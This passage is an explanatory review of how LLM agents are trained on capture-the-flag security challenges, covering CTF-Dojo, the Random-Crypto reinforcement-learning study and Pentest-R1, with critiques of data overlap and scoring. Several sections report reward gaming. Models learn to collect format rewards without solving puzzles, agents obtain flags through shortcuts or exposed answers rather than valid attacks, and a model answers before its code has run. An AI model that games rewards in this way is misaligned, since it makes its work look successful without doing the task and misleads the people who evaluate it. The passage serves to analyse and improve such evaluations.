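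Training made two passes through 486 sessions in batches of 16, so it updated each model only about 61 times. That seems too little to teach much new cryptography or reverse engineering. The models more likely learned to work in this scaffold and to make better use of what they already knew. Testing them in a different scaffold would show how much of the improvement carries over.

Scores rose steadily as the team added sessions. The 32B model's score rose almost linearly, by about two percentage points per hundred sessions. This increase must slow eventually, because at that rate, training on as many sessions as Cyber-Zero used would give a score above 200%.

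Using two teachers helped a little. The 32B model solved 29.4% of tasks after training on Qwen3-Coder's sessions alone, 31.3% on DeepSeek's alone and 31.9% on both. The paper attributes the gain to the variety, but combining the teachers also provided more sessions, and the improvement over DeepSeek's sessions alone was only two tasks. The teachers did complement each other in collecting the data. Of the 274 challenges, both solved 181, only Qwen3-Coder solved 44 and only DeepSeek solved 49.

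In 2025, the team described its 32B model as the best open-weight model on these benchmarks, although the same results table lists Cyber-Zero-32B with a higher score. Compared with proprietary systems of the time, the model scored just below Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 33.4%, and further below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 37.2%. Newer open-weight models have since overtaken both this model and Cyber-Zero-32B.

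### Did real execution make the difference?

Gains of this size do not require training signals from real execution, which the abstract calls "pivotal". Cyber-Zero collected its data from simulated sessions, without running any commands, and scored slightly higher than CTF-Dojo at all three model sizes. Each difference is less than 1.5 standard errors.

But Cyber-Zero used almost 20 times as much data. A fairer comparison is with its experiment on a tenth of the challenges, where the 14B model trained on roughly 950 simulated sessions. That model solved 58.2% of InterCode-CTF, slightly less than before training. CTF-Dojo's 14B model trained on about half as many sessions, all recorded, and solved 71.4%. This is the best available evidence that a model learns more from a recorded session than from a simulated one.

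The comparison with Cyber-Zero still doesn't isolate the effect of execution. CTF-Dojo also used a second teacher and different challenges, and its cap spread the sessions over many of them. A correct flag is weaker evidence of success in Cyber-Zero, because its terminal model had the flag from the start. CTF-Dojo therefore introduced real output and a meaningful success check at the same time. Training another model on sessions that ran in the containers but failed to capture a flag would help separate their effects.

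### Overlap with the test challenges

The team says it removed the benchmarks' challenges from its collection, but a comparison of the published lists suggests it missed some. Apart from spacing and punctuation, eleven CTF-Dojo challenges have the same names as challenges that Shao and colleagues list for NYU CTF Bench. Nine are from the 2017 edition of CSAW, the contest that supplied NYU CTF Bench's challenges, and two are from the 2021 qualifying round.

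At least one also has a matching description. pwn.college's *CSAW 2017 Quals* introduces a challenge with the line "We're on a highway to the danger zone", which NYU CTF Bench also uses for its challenge "zone". According to pwn.college, the archive's version of this contest has 14 challenges, and CTF-Dojo includes all of them except "Pilot". The team probably removed "Pilot" because it is also in NYU CTF Bench. The challenges with matching names are probably the same puzzles, though their files may differ.

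An overlapping challenge affects training only if a teacher solved it. CTF-Dojo's published list marks six of the eleven as solved by both teachers, but those marks are hard to trust. The list is in alphabetical order by competition, yet in every category, any challenges marked as solved only by Qwen3-Coder come first, followed by those marked as solved only by DeepSeek, and then those marked as solved by both. Real results would be very unlikely to fall into that order. In binary exploitation, these groups contain 2, 3 and 15 challenges, and a random ordering of those 20 results would produce this pattern about once in 155,000 times.

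The list also marks all 17 of its picoCTF challenges as unsolved. This is implausible because both teachers solved at least 70% of InterCode-CTF, which comes from the same high-school-level contest. The totals for each category may still be correct, but the individual marks probably don't show which challenges supplied the training data.

The overlap could greatly affect the result on NYU CTF Bench. The 32B model solved 11 more of that benchmark's tasks after training, so even a few remembered solutions would account for much of the gain. They could not explain the overall result, because the same model also improved from 62 to 83 of 131 tasks on InterCode-CTF and Cybench combined. Anyone with the task-by-task results could rescore the models without the eleven overlapping challenges, but retraining without them would be better.

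Removing duplicates from the 486 sessions also does nothing about the much larger amount of text that the Qwen3 models and the two teachers were trained on earlier. Nobody outside their developers knows whether this text included the benchmarks' write-ups. Comparing each model with its version from before the CTF-Dojo training removes part of the problem, because both versions learned from the same earlier text. But the CTF-Dojo training may make a model better at using what it had already memorised. A model that had memorised a method but kept failing to run its script would look more skilled once it had learned to use the scaffold.

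### What a captured flag proves about a session

CTF-Dojo judges a session mainly by whether it ended in the correct flag. This test is stricter than Cyber-Zero's, because the flag can't come from a model simulating the terminal. But it is still the flag-only selection that Milner and colleagues criticise, and a session passes even if the agent guessed the flag after 30 pointless commands.

In an audit of other benchmarks, 16.2% of recovered flags came from sessions that showed neither an attack nor a valid derivation of the flag. At that rate, about 79 of CTF-Dojo's 486 sessions would be unsound. The number could be higher, because nobody checked most of the containers for exposed flags, or lower, because the archive stores many answers only as hashes. The rate may also differ because the audited agents were newer and stronger than CTF-Dojo's teacher models.

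The limit of two sessions per challenge reduces the damage, because one leaky container can supply at most 0.4% of the data. The token limit may increase it. Agents in the audit used fewer techniques on average when they took a shortcut, so their sessions may also be shorter and more likely to fall within the limit.

Filtering by flag also discards some sessions in which the model solved the puzzle. When the archive rejected a correct answer, the session counted as a failure.

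There are only 486 sessions, so an independent team could check them all. It could classify how each agent obtained its flag, as CTF-ABACUS does, then train one model on the sessions with a demonstrated solution and another on a random selection of the same size. If the first model did no better, filtering by flag alone would be good enough for this kind of training. The CTF-Dojo paper proposes reinforcement learning as a next step. How a model obtains its flag would matter more there, because a model that discovered an exposed flag would earn a reward each time it took it, unless the training procedure set a limit like the one CTF-Dojo used.

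## Random-Crypto: reinforcement learning on generated cryptography puzzles

Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo trained models to imitate successful sessions. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts and learns from the reward each one earns. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, using cryptography puzzles that a program can generate in unlimited variants. With eight attempts per puzzle, the model solved 5 of 50 test puzzles before training and 45 afterwards. The training puzzles were all easy and most of the test puzzles were not, so much of this gain probably comes from learning to use the code-execution tool properly.

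### A program that writes puzzles

The generator, Random-Crypto, covers 50 families of challenges. More than 20 are classical ciphers or simple encodings, including the shift cipher. The rest involve modern cryptography with flaws such as badly chosen RSA keys, reused values in digital signatures and predictable random-number generators. For each challenge, the generator picks a family, chooses random settings such as the key, and encrypts a random flag. A language model then adds a background story of up to 30 words.

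The researchers generated 5,000 challenges for training and 50 for testing, and validated only the test challenges by hand. They sorted the families into easy, medium and hard. A person can solve an easy challenge within minutes without complex scripting, while a hard one may require advanced cryptography.

The model could send Python code to a server up to four times per challenge, read the output and then write the flag. The server ran whatever it received, and code that tried to list every six-character string crashed the container.

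### How GRPO compares attempts

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced for mathematics. It compares several attempts at the same challenge, eight in this project, and reinforces those that earned more than the group's average reward. The comparison gives each attempt a number called its advantage. If attempt i earned the reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

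Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose an attempt earns 1 for the correct flag and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.3. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, so a rare success influences the model more. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that problems few attempts solve can provide a strong training signal. When all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, which *RePO* (2025) describes as a weakness of GRPO on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

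Each training step used four challenges from a pool of 1,700 easy ones. A full run had 251 steps, so it included about 1,000 challenges and 8,000 attempts.

### Rewards for the flag and for form

Muzsai and colleagues published their paper in June 2025 and revised it in August. The June version lists these rewards:

| What the attempt achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| The submitted flag is correct | 1.0 |
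| The Python code runs without an error | 0.3 |
| The request to the tool has a valid format | 0.2 |
| The final answer has the required format | 0.1 |

An attempt can thus earn 0.6 without the correct flag. The team also deducted reward when the model answered right after calling the tool, because the model had made up the answer instead of computing it.

The smaller rewards give a weak model something to learn from before it finds many flags, but they can also reinforce good form when every attempt fails. Suppose eight attempts all fail, but four receive 0.6 each for good form and the other four receive 0.2. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the first four have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Making the smaller rewards ten times smaller would not help, because the standard deviation would shrink too and the advantages would stay the same.

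This probably explains why the team trained only on easy challenges. In early experiments with harder ones, the model learned to collect the superficial rewards and became worse at solving problems. On a hard puzzle, most groups of attempts would look like the example above.

### Solve rates before and after training

The researchers trained one version of the model with hints on its training challenges, one without hints, and a third, the "curriculum" version, with hints for the first 130 steps and none for the remaining 121. The table combines the August results with the June scores of two OpenAI models that had the same tool. The counts are calculated from the published proportions.

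| Model | Solved at least once in 8 attempts | Solved in at least 5 of 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 5 of 50 (10%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with hints | 45 of 50 (90%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained without hints | 44 of 50 (88%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, curriculum | 45 of 50 (90%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 of 50 (34%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
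| o3 | 46 of 50 (92%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |

The 90% is a pass@8 score, and an agent with a one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle per attempt would reach the same figure. Of the 45 puzzles that the model trained with hints solved, it solved 38 in only one to four of the eight attempts. The two columns imply that its average success rate on a single attempt is between 18% and 52%, compared with between 2% and 6% for the untrained model. The improvement is large even if the true rates are 18% and 6%.

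The June version instead reports a rise from 35% to 88% on the easy test puzzles, which is consistent with solving 6 of 17 puzzles before training and 15 after. Training without hints hardly helped, as the model solved only 7 of the 17. In the August version, the model trained without hints solved 44 of 50, which would have to include at least 11 of the same 17. The two versions must rest on different training runs or test conditions, so anyone who quotes a score should say which version it comes from.

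The leaderboard on the project page, *Random-Crypto* (2025), lists only the team's own model. The puzzles and training code are public, so an outside group could repeat the work.

### Learning the tool or learning cryptography

At the start of training, the model often wrote code that would have revealed the flag, then made up an answer without waiting for the output. A model can correct this habit without learning any cryptography. According to the June version of the paper, the share of code that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56% during training, and the share of correctly formatted answers rose from about 40% to nearly 80%. The share of tool requests that were valid stayed at about 95% because the researchers had already refined the prompt.

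The average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.9. Better-running code and better-formatted answers account for only about 0.09 of this rise under the published reward values, so the rest must come mainly from more correct flags or fewer deductions. But a model that learns to wait for its code's output will also submit more correct flags, including ones its code could already find.

The difficulty of the test puzzles is a stronger reason to suspect that the model mostly learned to use the tool. If 17 of the 50 were easy, the best trained models solved at least 28 of the other 33. Practice on simple ciphers is unlikely to have taught an 8-billion-parameter model how to attack RSA or elliptic curves. More likely, the model already knew something about these attacks and learned to carry them out in this setup. Some of the puzzles may also be easier than labeled.

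GPT-4.1's 34% fits this explanation. GPT-4.1 is much stronger than Llama-3.1-8B and presumably has more knowledge of cryptography, but it had no practice with the tool. The researchers wrote the prompt for the small Llama model, and they report that o3 was often confused about whether it could run code.

A control model would separate the two effects. Researchers could train a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B with the same tool, rewards and number of steps, but on programming puzzles that involve no cryptography, and then give both copies the 50-puzzle test. The control's improvement would show how much comes from learning the interface, and any further improvement in the copy trained on Random-Crypto would come from practice with cryptography. As a first check that requires no further training, researchers could rerun the untrained model in a scaffold that rejects any answer given before the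 tool returns its output.

### Tests on outside challenges

The June version includes a test on eight cryptography challenges from picoCTF. Each of the three trained models solved three, and the untrained model solved two. A difference of one challenge is almost no evidence that the training carries over.

The August version uses 120 picoCTF challenges from several categories, 95 of which include files that the agent could not process efficiently, such as compiled programs, images or network recordings. The models trained with hints or with the curriculum each solved 18% (about 21 or 22 challenges) in up to eight attempts. The text gives the untrained model's score as 10% (12 challenges), but the improvements listed in the results table imply about 7% (8 or 9 challenges). By the rough method used for earlier comparisons, the gain is about 2.6 standard errors with the 7% baseline and 1.7 with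 the 10% baseline. Some of the skill probably carries over, but how much is uncertain.

The model trained without hints did about as well as the others on Random-Crypto, but it solved only 8% of the picoCTF challenges, hardly more than the untrained model. If training had taught it only how to use the tool, it should have improved on picoCTF as well. Some of what it learned may therefore work only on puzzles like the generator's.

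Muzsai and colleagues also tested the models on AICrypto, a set of 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography. The untrained model answered 4% of the questions correctly at least once in eight attempts, compared with 19% for the curriculum model and 3% and 4% for the other two trained models. The researchers interpret the curriculum model's gain as a sign of transferable problem-solving.

The scores are too low to support that interpretation. Each question has four to eight options. If one is correct, eight random guesses would include it at least once about 66% of the time with eight options and 90% with four. A model that scores 4% must be failing for some reason other than ignorance, most likely because it doesn't give its answer in a form the grader accepts. The prompt still asked for a flag, so the curriculum model may have adapted better to the change of format.

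### What generated puzzles can and cannot rule out

Every generated challenge has a new key and a new flag, so a model can't have memorised the answer or seen a write-up of that exact puzzle. The generator can also produce an unlimited number of them. However, the puzzles use known methods. Explanations of shift ciphers and weak RSA keys are common on the web, and Llama's original training data almost certainly included many of them.

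The training and test puzzles also come from the same generator, so they share a storytelling style, a flag format and a way of presenting the encrypted text, which a model can learn to recognise. A programming mistake can spread across puzzles too. If one family accidentally exposes its flag, training rewards the model for taking it in every training puzzle from that family, and nobody checked the 5,000 training puzzles individually.

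A better test would leave whole families out of training and report the results on them separately. Training only on easy families already does this partly, so breaking down the 45 solved puzzles by difficulty would be a useful start. Testing on puzzles from an independently written generator would be even stronger.

### Later work

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained another 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO in two stages. In the first, the model predicted the next step in more than 500 expert walkthroughs and earned rewards for matching the expert's commands. In the second, it attempted InterCode-CTF challenges in a sandbox. A flag earned 1.0, each command that ran successfully earned 0.1, and each failed command subtracted 0.1. Attempts lasted up to eight turns, so a model could earn as much as 0.8 by running harmless commands without finding the flag. This makes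 it even more important than in Random-Crypto to ask whether the model learned to solve challenges or only to issue valid commands.

The table gives the number of tasks solved in up to three attempts. AutoPenBench is a benchmark of penetration-testing tasks.

| Training | Cybench (40 tasks) | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Imitation of the walkthroughs | 3 | 1 |
| GRPO on the walkthroughs | 5 | 3 |
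| GRPO in InterCode-CTF | 4 | 3 |
| Both GRPO stages | 6 | 8 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that both stages are critical. The AutoPenBench results partly support this, but on Cybench the second stage added only one solved task. Some of the walkthroughs came from HackTheBox, which also supplied 17 of Cybench's 40 tasks, so a repeat of the study should check for overlap. InterCode-CTF is also no longer a fair test for this model, which was trained on it.

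Further training can also make a model worse at CTF challenges. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares two models built from the same starting model. The starting model solved 19.68% of NYU CTF Bench, while one of the models built from it solved 4.79% and the other 23.40%. These percentages fit 37, 9 and 44 solves out of 188 challenges.

Real software bugs are an alternative to generated puzzles. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning in which the agent must produce an input that triggers a particular known bug. OSS-Fuzz, a project that tests open-source software, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases, so the training doesn't depend on the patterns of a single puzzle generator. The reward is harder to compute than in Random-Crypto, where the grader only has to compare two strings, because a large program can crash in dozens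 of ways and the grader has to identify the right crash. A common check accepts an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. This check rejects correct answers when the repair was incomplete.
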